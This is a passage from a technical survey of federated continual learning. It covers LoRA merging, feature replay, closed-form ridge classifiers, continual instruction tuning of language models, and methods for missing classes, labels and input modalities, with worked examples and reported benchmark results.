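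Freezing the pretrained weights keeps them from losing earlier knowledge or drifting apart between clients, and they don't have to be sent in every round. This works if the frozen features are also useful for classes that arrive later. *Enhancing Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Spatial-Temporal Statistics Aggregation* (Guan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned features for wheels and metal frames from pictures of cars. The network can already represent a bicycle, so the model only has to learn the boundary around the new class.

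Pretraining isn't enough if the pretrained weights aren't frozen. In *Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes* (Salami, Buzzega and colleagues, 2024), clients used FedAvg to train all of a pretrained ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, with data heavily skewed across clients. The final accuracy was 30.6%, compared with 92.8% for the same network trained on all the data at once.

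### Prompts and low-rank adapters

A *prompt* is a set of learned vectors that a client feeds into the attention layers alongside the image, without changing the network's weights. Some methods keep a pool of prompts and pick the ones that best match each image. These methods are sensitive to differences between clients' data. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a federated version of L2P, one such method, fell from 83.9% under mild skew to 55.0% under strong skew. A plausible reason is that clients with very different data learn incompatible prompts.

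*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, changes the weights themselves, but only in a restricted way. If a layer has the frozen weight matrix $W_0$, the client trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ and uses

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, $W_0$ has 589,824 entries. With rank 4, $B$ is 768 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 768, so the client trains and sends 6,144 numbers, about 1% as many.

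LoRA creates a new problem for the server, because the model uses the product of two matrices, and averaging each matrix separately generally doesn't give the average product. Suppose both matrices are single numbers. Client 1 returns $B=1$ and $A=4$, a weight change of 4. Client 2 returns $B=3$ and $A=2$, a change of 6. The average change is 5, but the averaged factors are 2 and 3, and their product is 6. The error can be much larger. If one client returns $B=2$, $A=3$ and the other returns $B=-2$, $A=-3$, both changes are 6, but averaging the factors gives a change of 0.

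Clients start each round from the same factors, so such extreme cases should be rare. The server could average the products instead, but the result generally has a higher rank and no longer fits into two thin matrices. If all clients share one factor, averaging the factors gives the same result as averaging the products. For example, with a shared $A=3$ and $B$ values of 1 and 3, the products are 3 and 9, and both methods give 6.

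### PILoRA: adapters that add up

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *PILoRA*, train a new pair of LoRA matrices for each task and add them to the old ones, factor by factor. After two tasks the weight change is

$$(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1.$$

The last two terms are cross terms that belong to neither task. If task 1 learned $1\times 2$ and task 2 learned $3\times 1$, their changes add up to 5, but the summed factors give $4\times 3=12$. PILoRA penalises overlap between the tasks' first factors, so that their changes affect different directions of the layer's output. This partly separates the tasks but doesn't remove the cross terms. Training on task 2 can adapt to these terms, but they also affect the layer's output for task 1's images, which are no longer available for training.

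PILoRA replaces the usual last layer with one learned prototype per class, and the model picks the class whose prototype is closest to the image's features. A client with no images of a class still returns a useless prototype for it. The server therefore compares each client's prototype with the average features that clients report for that class, and gives more weight to prototypes close to those averages.

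In the ablation on CIFAR-100, with ten clients and ten tasks, the prototypes mattered far more than the adapters:

| Version | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full PILoRA | 68.5% |
| No adapters, backbone completely frozen | 67.8% |
| Adapters without the overlap penalty | 67.1% |
| Server takes a plain average of the prototypes | 41.4% |
| Clients train the whole backbone | 13.3% |

The adapters added 0.7 points to a frozen network, and without the overlap penalty they made it slightly worse. PILoRA places them in only one of the transformer's blocks, which limits what they can do. With the published setting of 0.2, the printed formula for weighting prototypes would make the largest weight only 1.22 times the smallest, which can hardly explain a gain of 27 points. The code may divide by that setting where the formula multiplies.

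### LoRM: merging by matching outputs

Salami, Buzzega and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-form merging of parameter-efficient modules for Federated Continual Learning*, start from an older rule for merging models, RegMean. It looks for the one layer whose outputs are closest to those of every client's layer on that client's own inputs. If client $i$ has weights $W_i$ and the columns of $X_i$ are its inputs, the best merged layer is

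$$W_M = \Bigl(\sum_i W_i X_i X_i^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i X_i X_i^\top\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

When the inputs and weights are single numbers, the formula averages the clients' weights in proportion to their sums of squared inputs. Suppose client 1 has the weight 2 and its squared inputs sum to 9, and client 2 has the weight 6 and a sum of 1. The merged weight is $(2\times 9+6\times 1)/10=2.4$, whereas a plain average would be 4. The formula has the same form as the curvature-weighted combination of old optima described earlier, with $X_iX_i^\top$ as the curvature.

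The rule doesn't determine both LoRA factors at once, since $2\times 3$ and $1\times 6$ give the same layer. LoRM's solution is to hold one factor fixed:

1. In the first round, all clients share $A$ and train only $B$. (LoRA starts with $B=0$, so fixing $B$ first would leave the product at zero and nothing would change.)
2. The server merges the $B$ matrices with a version of the formula above and sends out the result.
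3. In the next round, clients share that $B$ and train $A$, and so on in alternation.
4. After the last task, the server uses RegMean again to merge the weight changes from all tasks.

In LoRM, clients send only the diagonal of $X_iX_i^\top$, which saves bandwidth and reveals less but ignores correlations between inputs. Only the merging step is closed-form. Clients still train by gradient descent on their own skewed data, and LoRM merges any biases that result.

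On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, FedAvg with LoRA reached 53.1%. Merging clients by LoRM's rule but averaging the tasks reached 71.4%, and the full method reached 77.4%. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of everyday objects, the same three methods reached 57.0%, 75.1% and 75.6%. Most of the gain came from the way LoRM merges clients. In the main results for the same settings, LoRM scored 84.2% and 72.5%, so differences of a few points mean little. On text, LoRM sorted requests into 150 intents with 84.8% accuracy under the mildest skew, against 74.2% for RegMean.

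### Replaying features instead of images

When the backbone barely changes, the server can replay old *features* and doesn't need old images. This is the idea behind hierarchical generative prototypes, or HGP. Clients train one shared prompt and a last layer. For each of its classes, a client then computes the mean and variance of every feature and sends these to the server. They define a Gaussian distribution, which the server can sample from. To retrain the last layer, the server repeats these steps:

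1. It picks a class, in proportion to how many examples the class has.
2. It picks a client, in proportion to that client's share of the class.
3. It draws a feature vector from that client's Gaussian for that class.

Keeping the clients' Gaussians separate matters when their images look different. If one client's features for "cat" centre on 0 and another's on 4, a single Gaussian fitted to both would produce many samples around 2, where neither client has any cats. Drawing a sample takes very little compute compared with running an image through the network, so sampling from Gaussians avoids most of the computation that the image generators in the previous section need.

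Salami and colleagues separated the effect of the prompt from the effect of retraining the last layer. These are the final accuracies on CIFAR-100 under the strongest skew:

| What clients train | Server only averages | Server also retrains the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 30.6% | 82.5% |
| Prompt and last layer | 52.3% | 90.2% |

Most of the damage is evidently in the last layer, which favours recent classes and the classes a client has. Prompts help by keeping features similar across clients, so correcting the last layer is nearly enough. But the old Gaussians describe the features as they were before later changes to the prompt, so the method depends on those changes moving the features only a little. What these means and variances reveal about the clients' data is covered in the section on privacy.

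### Solving for the last layer exactly

If the backbone doesn't change at all, the server can go further and compute the best last layer with a formula. Let $f$ be an image's feature vector and $y$ its label, written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A linear layer $W$ gives the class scores $W^\top f$. *Ridge regression* chooses the $W$ that minimises

$$\sum \lVert W^\top f - y\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2,$$

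where the sum runs over all examples and the second term discourages large weights. At the minimum the slope is zero:

$$\sum f\,(f^\top W - y^\top) + \lambda W = 0.$$

Moving the terms without $W$ to the other side gives

$$W = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,C, \qquad G = \sum f f^\top, \qquad C = \sum f y^\top.$$

$G$ and $C$ are sums with one term per example. Each client can add up its own terms and send the totals, and the server adds these to the totals from earlier tasks. The final sums don't depend on which client holds an example or when it arrived, so the classifier is exactly the one that ridge regression would produce on the pooled data of all clients and tasks. A new class only adds a column to $C$.

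For example, suppose client A has one picture of a cat with features $(1,0)$ in task 1, and client B has one picture of a dog with features $(1,1)$ in task 2. Then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This $G$ has an inverse, so we can set $\lambda=0$. The solution scores "cat" as $f_1-f_2$ and "dog" as $f_2$, which classifies both pictures correctly. After task 1 alone, the cat score was essentially $f_1$, which would have classified the dog as a cat. Adding the dog data corrected the cat score, even though the cat pictures were no longer available. In the earlier MNIST experiment, networks trained on one pair of digits after another failed to make this kind of correction.

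Here, "doesn't forget" means that accuracy on old classes falls no further than it would for a ridge classifier trained on all the data at once. Accuracy can still fall as new classes compete with old ones. The guarantee also requires squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss, which has no closed-form solution. *AFCL* (Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the two losses usually perform about equally well.

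*AFCL* extends Fed3R and AFL, two earlier federated methods that, according to *VAFL* (2026), fit such classifiers without a stream of new classes. In AFCL, each client sends its ridge classifier and its regularised $G$, and the server can work out $C$ from the two. The server treats every new batch of data as if it came from a new client, so clients don't have to move through tasks together. The sums also let the server remove withdrawn examples. In *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026), it does this in one round and gets the classifier it would have had without them.

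### The size of G, and FedRAN

A linear classifier works better when the features spread the classes further apart. Many closed-form methods therefore multiply the features by a fixed random matrix to get a much longer vector, then set the negative entries to zero. *CFSSeg* (2024) justifies this with Cover's theorem, which states that a flat boundary is more likely to separate the classes after a nonlinear mapping into more dimensions.

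The drawback is the size of $G$, which has one entry for every pair of features. With 10,000 features, each client would send 100 million entries in every task, or 400 MB at 32 bits each. Sending half of $G$ is enough because it is symmetric. $C$ needs only 4 MB for 100 classes. If $G$ were well described by its 100 strongest directions, a client could instead send those directions and their strengths, which take about a million numbers, or 4 MB.

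In STSA-E, a version of Guan and co-authors' method that needs less communication, clients send only $C$ and the number of examples per class. The server estimates $G$ from how much the clients' class averages differ. The variance of an average over 25 images is 1/25 that of single images, so the server can scale the variance back up. This works if every client's images of a class are a random sample from the same population. If the clients are hospitals with different scanners, part of the variance comes from the scanners, and the scaling exaggerates that part.

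Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *FedRAN*, compress $G$ directly:

1. Each client computes its random features and decomposes them with the SVD. It keeps the $r$ strongest directions $V$ and their strengths $\sigma$, so that $G\approx V\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2)\,V^\top$.
2. It sends $V$, $\sigma$ and the exact $C$.
3. To merge two summaries, the server scales the directions in each by their strengths and puts the two sets side by side. The resulting matrix $S$ satisfies $SS^\top = G_a+G_b$, where $G_a$ and $G_b$ are the two compressed matrices.
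4. It decomposes $S$ and again keeps the $r$ strongest directions. It does this across clients, and then with the summary from earlier tasks.
5. It solves the ridge problem within the remaining directions: $W = V(\mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2)+\lambda I)^{-1}V^\top C$.

Because the server discards directions after each merge, the result depends on the order of merging. Suppose the server can keep only one direction. Client A's data have a strength of 10 in one direction, and clients B and C each have a strength of 6 in another. If the server merges A and B first, it discards B's direction, and then C's as well. If it merges B and C first, their combined strength is 12, so it keeps their direction and discards A's. Arockiaraj and co-authors prove that the error in $G$ is at most the sum, over all cuts, of the largest strength discarded (measured as $\sigma^2$). This bound is small if the server keeps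 enough directions, and the accuracies were almost the same for all degrees of skew.

They tested FedRAN with five clients and a pretrained ResNet-18, a small image network. The results on CIFAR-100 in five tasks, under the strongest skew, were:

| Method | Final accuracy | Data sent per client and task | Computing time per client and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARGET (trains by gradient descent) | 30.8% | 4,284 MB | 320 s |
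| STSA-E | 64.2% | 195 MB | 1.8 s |
| FedRAN | 67.3% | 134 MB | 3.5 s |

FedRAN's headline result is that it sent 31 to 122 times less data than TARGET. Compared with STSA-E, its closest competitor, it sent 1.5 to 2.8 times less, took longer on two of three datasets, and was 0.2 to 3.1 points more accurate at the end. The compression was also milder than in the 4 MB example. For CIFAR-100, FedRAN kept 2,048 directions out of 8,192 features, a quarter of the full $G$.

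### What a frozen backbone can't do

Closed-form methods find the best linear classifier for the backbone's features but can't improve those features. If the backbone maps two classes to the same place, no $W$ can separate them. *CFSSeg* describes this as a loss of plasticity. The random features are meant to reduce it, but they can only recombine what the backbone has extracted.

The backbone can matter more than the method. Under the strongest skew, FedRAN's final accuracy on ImageNet-R was 48.0% with ResNet-18 and 59.2% with ViT-B/16, a much larger gap than that between FedRAN and STSA-E. In the ViT experiments, clients also fine-tuned the network on the first task before freezing it. Guan and co-authors do the same in the first stage. This fine-tuning adapts the features to the application but ties them to whichever classes came first.

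This limit also applies to small trainable parts, but less severely. The accuracies below are for the mildest skew that Salami and co-authors tested on each dataset. "All data at once" means training the backbone on all the data without splitting them across clients or tasks.

| Dataset | All data at once | PILoRA | LoRM | HGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 92.8% | 76.5% | 87.0% | 90.4% |
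| CUB-200 (bird species) | 86.0% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 80.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98.4% | 48.4% | 84.2% | 88.0% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions of objects) | 84.0% | 53.7% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that mislead classifiers) | 54.6% | 19.6% | 37.3% | 41.6% |
| Cars-196 (car models) | 85.6% | 37.6% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

HGP comes within about two points of the upper limit on everyday objects but ends 33 points below it on car models. Unfamiliar-looking images can't be the whole explanation, since satellite images look less like ordinary photographs than cars do. It probably also matters whether pretraining required the distinctions that the new task needs. Telling one saloon car from another takes details that a network can ignore if it was trained to recognise cars in general. These gaps include the losses from skewed clients and separate tasks, so they overstate the accuracy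 lost by training only small parts.

Test images that resemble the pretraining data can also inflate the methods' measured accuracy. ImageNet-R shows ImageNet classes in different styles, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet has already learned the classes that the benchmark treats as new. Guo and colleagues chose a backbone pretrained without labels because of a related concern, that the pretraining data might overlap with the clients' private data. The results are little evidence of how well the methods would learn to recognize a rare disease that no public dataset contains.

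### Continual tuning of language models

A ridge classifier picks from a list of classes, so it's poorly suited to a model that writes free text, and work on language models mostly uses LoRA instead. In *instruction tuning*, the model trains on pairs of an instruction and a good response, and in the federated version each client holds its own pairs, as *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

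*Federated Continual Instruction Tuning* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed continual version. This benchmark uses LLaVA-1.5-7b, a language model with seven billion weights that also accepts images, and twelve datasets of questions about subjects such as charts, geometry puzzles and scanned book covers. Fifty clients hold the data and five take part in each round, with ten rounds per stage. Clients train LoRA matrices of rank 8 and the small component that connects the image encoder to the language model. In one scenario all clients learn the same task at each stage, and in the other they may learn different ones.

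DISCO stores a separate LoRA module for each task at the server. Updates arrive without task labels, so each client also runs its instructions through a frozen text encoder and sends the average of the resulting vectors. If this average has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with that of a stored task, the server merges the update into that task's module. Otherwise, it starts a new one. When a user asks a question, the model compares it with the stored averages and converts the similarities into module weights using a softmax with a temperature of 0.05. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so a small difference in similarity is enough for one module to dominate.

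With eight tasks in sequence and moderate skew, the average score over all tasks at the end was:

| Method | Clients learn the same task | Clients may learn different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| FedAvg with LoRA | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| EWC | 47.9% | 58.0% |
| O-LoRA, the best rival | 49.9% | 59.7% |
| DISCO | 56.2% | 63.3% |
| All data at once | 66.6% | 66.6% |

EWC barely helped, as in the earlier image experiments. In DISCO's ablation, using all modules at full strength gave 51.7% in the first scenario, and using only the most similar one gave 55.7%, half a point short of the full method. DISCO's gain therefore comes mainly from choosing the right module. That is fairly easy here because each dataset has its own style of instruction, but users' questions in practice may be harder to match to a module. FedWeIT also needed to know the task, which DISCO guesses instead.

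Related systems use a learned router to send each input to one of several LoRA "experts". *PRISM* (2026) calls this the predominant design for federated continual learning with images and text, but disputes its premise that routing keeps the knowledge of different tasks in separate weights, describing the isolation as spurious. *Continual Learning with Elastic Regularization and Synthetic Replay for Federated MLLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) protects weights in place. It computes EWC importance separately for the image encoder, the language model and the connection between them, because these parts forget differently. It also gives less influence to client updates that point in conflicting directions, and replays synthetic examples. Neither approach addresses malicious clients that use the tuning to undo a model's safety training; a later section covers such attacks.

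## Incomplete data: missing classes, labels and kinds of input

The methods so far mostly assume that every example at a client has a correct label and every kind of input the model expects. A ridge classifier, for instance, can't add an unlabeled image to its sums. A client's data are *incomplete* if they lack something the shared model needs. They may have no examples of some class, missing or wrong labels, or none of some kind of input, such as MRI scans at a hospital without a scanner.

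Complete data can still be non-IID. *FLIGAN* (Maliakel, Ilager and Brandic, 2024) gives the example of two devices that photograph the same class of object in different light or from different angles. It also counts a shortage of data as incompleteness, though that is a difference of degree. *MAP* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) correctly treats absent classes as the extreme end of label skew, but a class's absence also changes what a client can do on its own. If one in 100 of a client's images shows a rare disease, it can count each of those images 50 times in training, but if none do, no weighting helps and the information has to come from other clients, earlier tasks or outside data.

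In a stream, these gaps also change over time. A class that is absent today may have been common in the last task, or may appear at another client next month.

### Missing classes

A classifier's last layer has a vector of weights $w_c$ for each class $c$. The score of class $c$ is $z_c = w_c \cdot h$, where $h$ is the image's feature vector, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_c$. For an image whose correct class is $y$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ makes these changes:

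$$w_y \leftarrow w_y + \eta\,(1-p_y)\,h, \qquad w_c \leftarrow w_c - \eta\, p_c\, h \quad \text{for every other class } c.$$

The step pulls the weights of the correct class towards the image's features and pushes the weights of every other class away from them. Suppose the shared model has to recognise cats, dogs and foxes, and one client has one picture of a cat and one of a dog but none of a fox. The table shows the factor by which each step multiplies $\eta h$.

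| Picture | Scores for cat, dog, fox | Cat weights | Dog weights | Fox weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2, 1, 1 | +0.42 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Dog | 1, 2, 1 | −0.21 | +0.42 | −0.21 |

The cat and dog weights each get one pull and one push, but the fox weights get only pushes. Foxes resemble dogs, so moving the fox weights away from dog features also lowers the fox score on pictures of foxes.

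Training on pooled data includes these pushes too, but there the fox pictures push the fox probability back up, and more strongly the lower it falls. With a single local step per round, the server's average would include pushes in both directions. With many local steps, a client without fox pictures keeps pushing the probability down, unopposed, for the whole round. If foxes belonged to an earlier task, no client has fox pictures any more, and even single steps don't help.

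In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. After one pass over the data, the weight vectors of the two absent classes were almost identical. This makes sense because training always pushes down the score of the higher-scoring absent class more strongly. So a client with images of neither class can also destroy the model's ability to tell the two apart.

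Their remedy, *restricted softmax*, multiplies the scores of absent classes by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 during local training:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\alpha_c z_c}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j z_j}}, \qquad \alpha_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the client has class } c,\\ \alpha & \text{if it doesn't.}\end{cases}$$

The push on an absent class then has size $\alpha p_c$. In the example, $\alpha=0.5$ reduces the push on the fox weights from 0.21 to 0.07 for each picture. With $\alpha=0$ the fox weights don't move. The fox class stays in the comparison with a fixed score of 0, so the client keeps learning to score its own classes above 0.

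Restricted softmax raised the average accuracy of FedAvg from 64.0% to 66.6% across four image datasets, with two networks tested on each. The gain ranged from 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 to 5.9 points on CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10. SCAFFOLD, the general correction for client drift described earlier, also averaged 66.6%, although it doesn't specifically address absent classes. Unlike SCAFFOLD, restricted softmax doesn't require clients to store or send anything extra.

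This may not be a problem for the client whose data has no foxes. Li and colleagues found that a network trained on only some of the classes in CIFAR-100 was better at those classes than one trained on all 100. In MAP, each client therefore also keeps a personal model for its own classes and trains it with the ordinary softmax.

All these experiments used fixed data. MFCL, which trains on changing data, goes further and leaves old classes out of the loss on new images altogether. This was among the most important parts of the method in the ablation described earlier.

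Another remedy is to give clients artificial examples of the classes they lack. FLIGAN does this for tables of numbers and categories. It trains a separate GAN for each class, beginning with the clients that have the most data on that class, and sends the generators to all clients. Clients then add synthetic rows for their scarce classes in small steps, retraining the classifier after each step until accuracy stops rising.

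Maliakel and colleagues tested FLIGAN with eight clients on five datasets. On network intrusion data, adding the first 408 synthetic rows to about 25,000 real ones raised accuracy from 75% to 98%. On census data, accuracy rose from 70% to 78%, but this took 15,000 synthetic rows. On a third dataset, the gain was four points. They stopped adding rows at the point where accuracy was highest, so the reported gains may be too high. Training also took 7 to 23 times as long as with FedAvg. The data were fixed here too, but the replay generators described earlier can do the same job when data arrive as a stream.

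### Missing labels

Clients often have much more data than labels. For example, a car's cameras record all day, but nobody labels the objects in the images. In *pseudo-labelling*, the client runs its unlabelled examples through the current model, keeps those the model predicts with confidence above a threshold, and trains on the predictions as if they were true labels.

How well a client can check those answers depends on where the true labels are. *FedUDG* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements. If every client has some labelled data, each can calibrate its own threshold. If only some clients have labels, the others have no local check. If only the server has a small labelled set, it can use that set to correct all clients, as long as the set resembles their data.

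Without a good check, a model's labelling mistakes reinforce themselves. Suppose a client has 100 unlabelled pictures of dogs and 100 of wolves, and the model has barely learned wolves. With a high confidence threshold, the client might accept 80 of the dogs as dogs, 10 wolves as wolves and 30 wolves as dogs. It then trains on three times as many wolves labelled "dog" as "wolf". In the next round the model will probably label even more wolves as dogs, and with higher confidence, so raising the threshold doesn't remove the mistake. Averaging the clients' models also spreads part of the mistake to clients that have never had a picture of a wolf.

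A stream of tasks makes this worse. Each task starts from a model that already contains the earlier mistakes, and any mislabelled pictures that a client stores for replay come back in every later task. The model's answers are also least reliable on new classes.

Unlabelled images from old classes can cause errors too. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) includes a test of this in central class-incremental learning. From the second task on, 20% or 50% of the unlabelled images came from earlier classes, but the learner could only assign labels from the current task. At 50%, even a learner that recognised the current classes perfectly would mislabel half of the images unless it could filter out those from earlier classes.

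One safeguard is to require more evidence before accepting a label. *SemiFed* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) accepts a pseudo-label only if models from several clients agree on it with high confidence. If three models each made a certain mistake 10% of the time, independently, all three would make it in only one case in 1,000. But the clients' models all start from the same shared model, and if that model has forgotten wolves, they will tend to be wrong together. This is less of a problem in the setting SemiFed was designed for, where each client has a fixed, partly labelled dataset. *FedIL* (2023), designed for incremental learning, instead requires that a confident label stay the same for some time. This filters out labels that fluctuate, but not those from a model that consistently mistakes wolves for dogs.

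Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Sylvas*, vary the threshold by class. For new classes it starts low, because a strict threshold would discard most of their examples, and rises as the model improves. For old classes it is always strict. The server trains the first model on a small labelled set and uses the same set to correct the average after each round. It chooses which devices take part partly by how many pseudo-labels each has and how confident the model is in them. The confidence criterion has an obvious weakness, since the mislabelled wolves would score well on it. The strict threshold for old classes is also safe only if replay has preserved the model's knowledge of them. Sun and colleagues did test the system on streams of mostly unlabelled data.

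FedRAN, the closed-form method with a compressed $G$, avoids the feedback loop by labelling images with class prototypes instead of the classifier. Each client averages the features of its own labelled images into one prototype per class, and gives an unlabelled image the label of the most similar prototype if the cosine similarity is at least 0.5. The prototypes depend only on true labels and the backbone is frozen, so mistakes in one task don't affect how clients label the next.

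Arockiaraj and colleagues tested this on class-incremental streams with strong skew. The gain over using only the labelled images was largest when 20% of the data had labels, and it shrank with more labels. At 20%, accuracy averaged over the stages of training was 3.3 points higher on CIFAR-100, 6.6 on ImageNet-R and 5.8 on VTAB, a mixture of everyday, medical and satellite images.

However, FedRAN's clients cannot assign a class for which they have no labelled example. The cosine limit of 0.5 is generous, since it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If a wolf's features have a similarity of 0.8 to the dog prototype and the client has no labelled wolves, the client labels the wolf a dog. The server then permanently adds the wolf's features to the dog column of $C$. The theory still guarantees a result close to that of a ridge classifier trained on the pooled data, but with the same wrong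 labels.

Correct pseudo-labels can also do harm. *FedUDG* points out that if the unlabelled clients' images look different from those of the labelled clients, a model can get the right answer through a shortcut that works only for one kind of image, and training on that answer strengthens the shortcut. A later section compares the standard continual methods under equal conditions, including how much accuracy they lose as labels become scarcer.

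### Wrong labels

If a client's annotators know only cats and dogs, they may label the first wolves they see as dogs. *FedRNC* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this *spatio-temporal label misalignment*, meaning that the correct class exists only in a later task or at another client. Ordinary label-cleaning methods look for correct examples of each class in the current data, but here there are no correctly labelled wolves. The mistake may do little damage at first, because the model treats the wolves as odd-looking dogs. It becomes harmful when another client starts to learn wolves under the correct label while the first client keeps replaying them as dogs.

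Replay can also help to solve the problem, because a stored image is still there to correct once some client has learned its class. FedRNC does this in the following steps:

1. After a few passes over the data, each client records the loss on every image. Networks tend to learn correctly labelled images faster, so the client fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses. It puts images from the low-loss group in a "clean" memory and the others in a "noisy" one.
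2. Clients train briefly on their clean memories, and the server averages the results into one model that all clients use to compute features.
3. Each client averages the features of its clean images into one prototype per class. The server averages these across clients and sends out the whole set, including prototypes of classes that a given client has never had.
4. The client compares its stored images with all the prototypes. For each of its own labels, it computes what share of the images lies closest to each foreign class.
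5. It combines these shares over all labels in the task, relabels a corresponding number of the images that are closest to the foreign prototype, and moves relabelled images from the noisy memory to the clean one.

Suppose that 20% of the images labelled "dog" and 5% of those labelled "cat" are closest to the wolf prototype. FedRNC combines these shares with a geometric mean, which gives $\sqrt{0.20\times0.05}=0.10$. If no image labelled "cat" is closest to the wolf prototype, the mean is $\sqrt{0.20\times 0}=0$, and by the printed formula the client relabels nothing. We would expect this in practice, since people mistake wolves for dogs and not for cats.

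The experiments avoid this problem because of how Huang and colleagues created the wrong labels. In each task they hid some classes and spread their images evenly at random over the remaining labels, so every label contained some images of each hidden class. They tested the method on class-incremental streams, and the table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 for different shares of wrong labels. SPR, which they combined with federated training, is a method for cleaning labels in centralized continual learning.

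| Method | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 15.7% | 14.6% | 12.9% |
| TARGET (synthetic images) | 32.5% | 29.4% | 27.0% |
| SPR | 41.3% | 39.8% | 37.5% |
| Re-Fed (stored images) | 46.7% | 41.5% | 36.6% |
| FedRNC | 45.7% | 44.2% | 44.5% |
| FedRNC with every wrong label corrected | 51.1% | 52.3% | 52.8% |

With 20% of labels wrong, Re-Fed, which does no cleaning, was a point better than FedRNC, but it lost ten points as the share of wrong labels rose to 60%. FedRNC lost about one point. TARGET, which stores no images, lost less than Re-Fed but started much lower. On handwritten characters and Tiny-ImageNet, FedRNC was the best method at every noise level, leading by 9.3 and 5.2 points respectively at 60%.

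The values in the last row rise with the amount of noise, probably because the mislabelled images come from classes the client otherwise lacks. Once their labels are corrected, having more of these images makes the client's data more complete. Some of FedRNC's advantage at high noise probably has the same cause, and wouldn't appear if the wrong labels only mixed up classes the client already had.

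When the classes and the amount of noise also varied between clients, accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet was 33% to 36%, which was 1.7 to 6.3 points above the best competing method. Both stages of cleaning improved accuracy. In the ablation with uniform noise, the full method reached 40.4%, compared with 32.6% without loss filtering and 34.8% without prototypes. Discarding the suspicious images without relabelling any gave 35.7%. Adding the cleaning steps to other replay methods also helped. On handwritten characters with 60% wrong labels, they raised the accuracy of Re-Fed from 52.5% to 67.1% and that of GLFC from 53.7% to 65.8%.

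These labeling errors are accidental. Clients that mislabel data on purpose could also corrupt the prototypes that the correction depends on, and a later section covers such clients.

### Missing kinds of input

A model may combine several kinds of input (*modalities*), such as a scan, a blood test and a doctor's notes. Usually one part of the network (an encoder) processes each kind, and a final part combines the results. A hospital without the scanner can't train the scan encoder, so it returns that encoder unchanged, and the server averages it with the versions that other hospitals have improved. If half of the hospitals lack the scanner and all count equally, this halves the encoder's progress in every round. Where the scanner is missing, the final part also has to work without the scan features it was built to use.

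When a kind of input is missing, the simplest remedy is to replace it with zeros. *FediLoRA* (2025) lists others, including reconstructing the missing input from those that are present and substituting a class prototype.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *FedMAC*, consider clients that lack one kind of input altogether, as well as the messier case in which the gaps vary from one record to the next. Their model handles a record like this:

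1. A shared encoder turns each available input into a feature vector.
2. For each missing input, the model inserts a learned vector, one per kind of input. Clients train these vectors, and the server averages them with the rest of the model.
3. The model rebuilds each vector as a mixture of the other vectors, from the same record and from other records, with more weight on similar ones.
4. A small network decides how far to rely on the original vector and how far on the rebuilt one. The classifier then uses all the results together.

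During training, two *contrastive* losses pull together the vectors that belong to the same record and push apart those from different records. This trains the encoder to extract the information that the inputs share, which the remaining inputs can supply when others are missing.

The learned vector in step 2 is the same for every patient, so it can only indicate that an input is missing. Information about the patient has to come from the other inputs, in step 3.

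The test used 3,963 heart recordings (ECGs) in five diagnostic classes, divided among 32 clients. Nguyen and colleagues treated each of the 12 leads, the electrical views of the heart in a standard ECG, as a separate kind of input, and deleted leads at random from both the training and test data. The results below are for clients with similar data. FedProx has no way to handle missing inputs.

| Leads with gaps | Recordings affected | FedProx | FedMAC | FedMAC without rebuilding | FedMAC without contrastive losses |
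|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 76.7% | 77.4% | 77.8% | 73.5% |
| All | 80% | 57.0% | 67.0% | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 46.5% | 72.3% | 68.2% | 61.6% |

With few gaps, FedMAC was hardly better than FedProx. Its advantage was largest in the last row, although less data was missing there than in the row above. When only some leads have gaps, the affected leads can differ between clients, and this mismatch evidently hurts FedProx more than the amount of missing data does. Rebuilding also helped only in this case.

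Leads are a favourable example because all 12 record the same heartbeat from different angles. A blood test contains much less of what an MRI scan would show, so these results are weak evidence for the hospital without a scanner. FedMAC also assumes fixed data, as does most federated work on missing inputs. *FedTaste* (2026), in which clients with all inputs act as teachers for clients that lack some, leaves changing environments to future work.

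Most continual learning methods for missing inputs, including the two described here, train in one place instead of across devices. *Efficient Prompting for Continual Adaptation to Missing Modalities* (2025) treats each combination of available inputs as a new domain in domain-incremental learning. With sound, video and text there are seven combinations, because each input can be present or absent but at least one must be present. *DeLo* (2026) uses low-rank experts to learn a sequence of tasks with incomplete inputs and no stored data.

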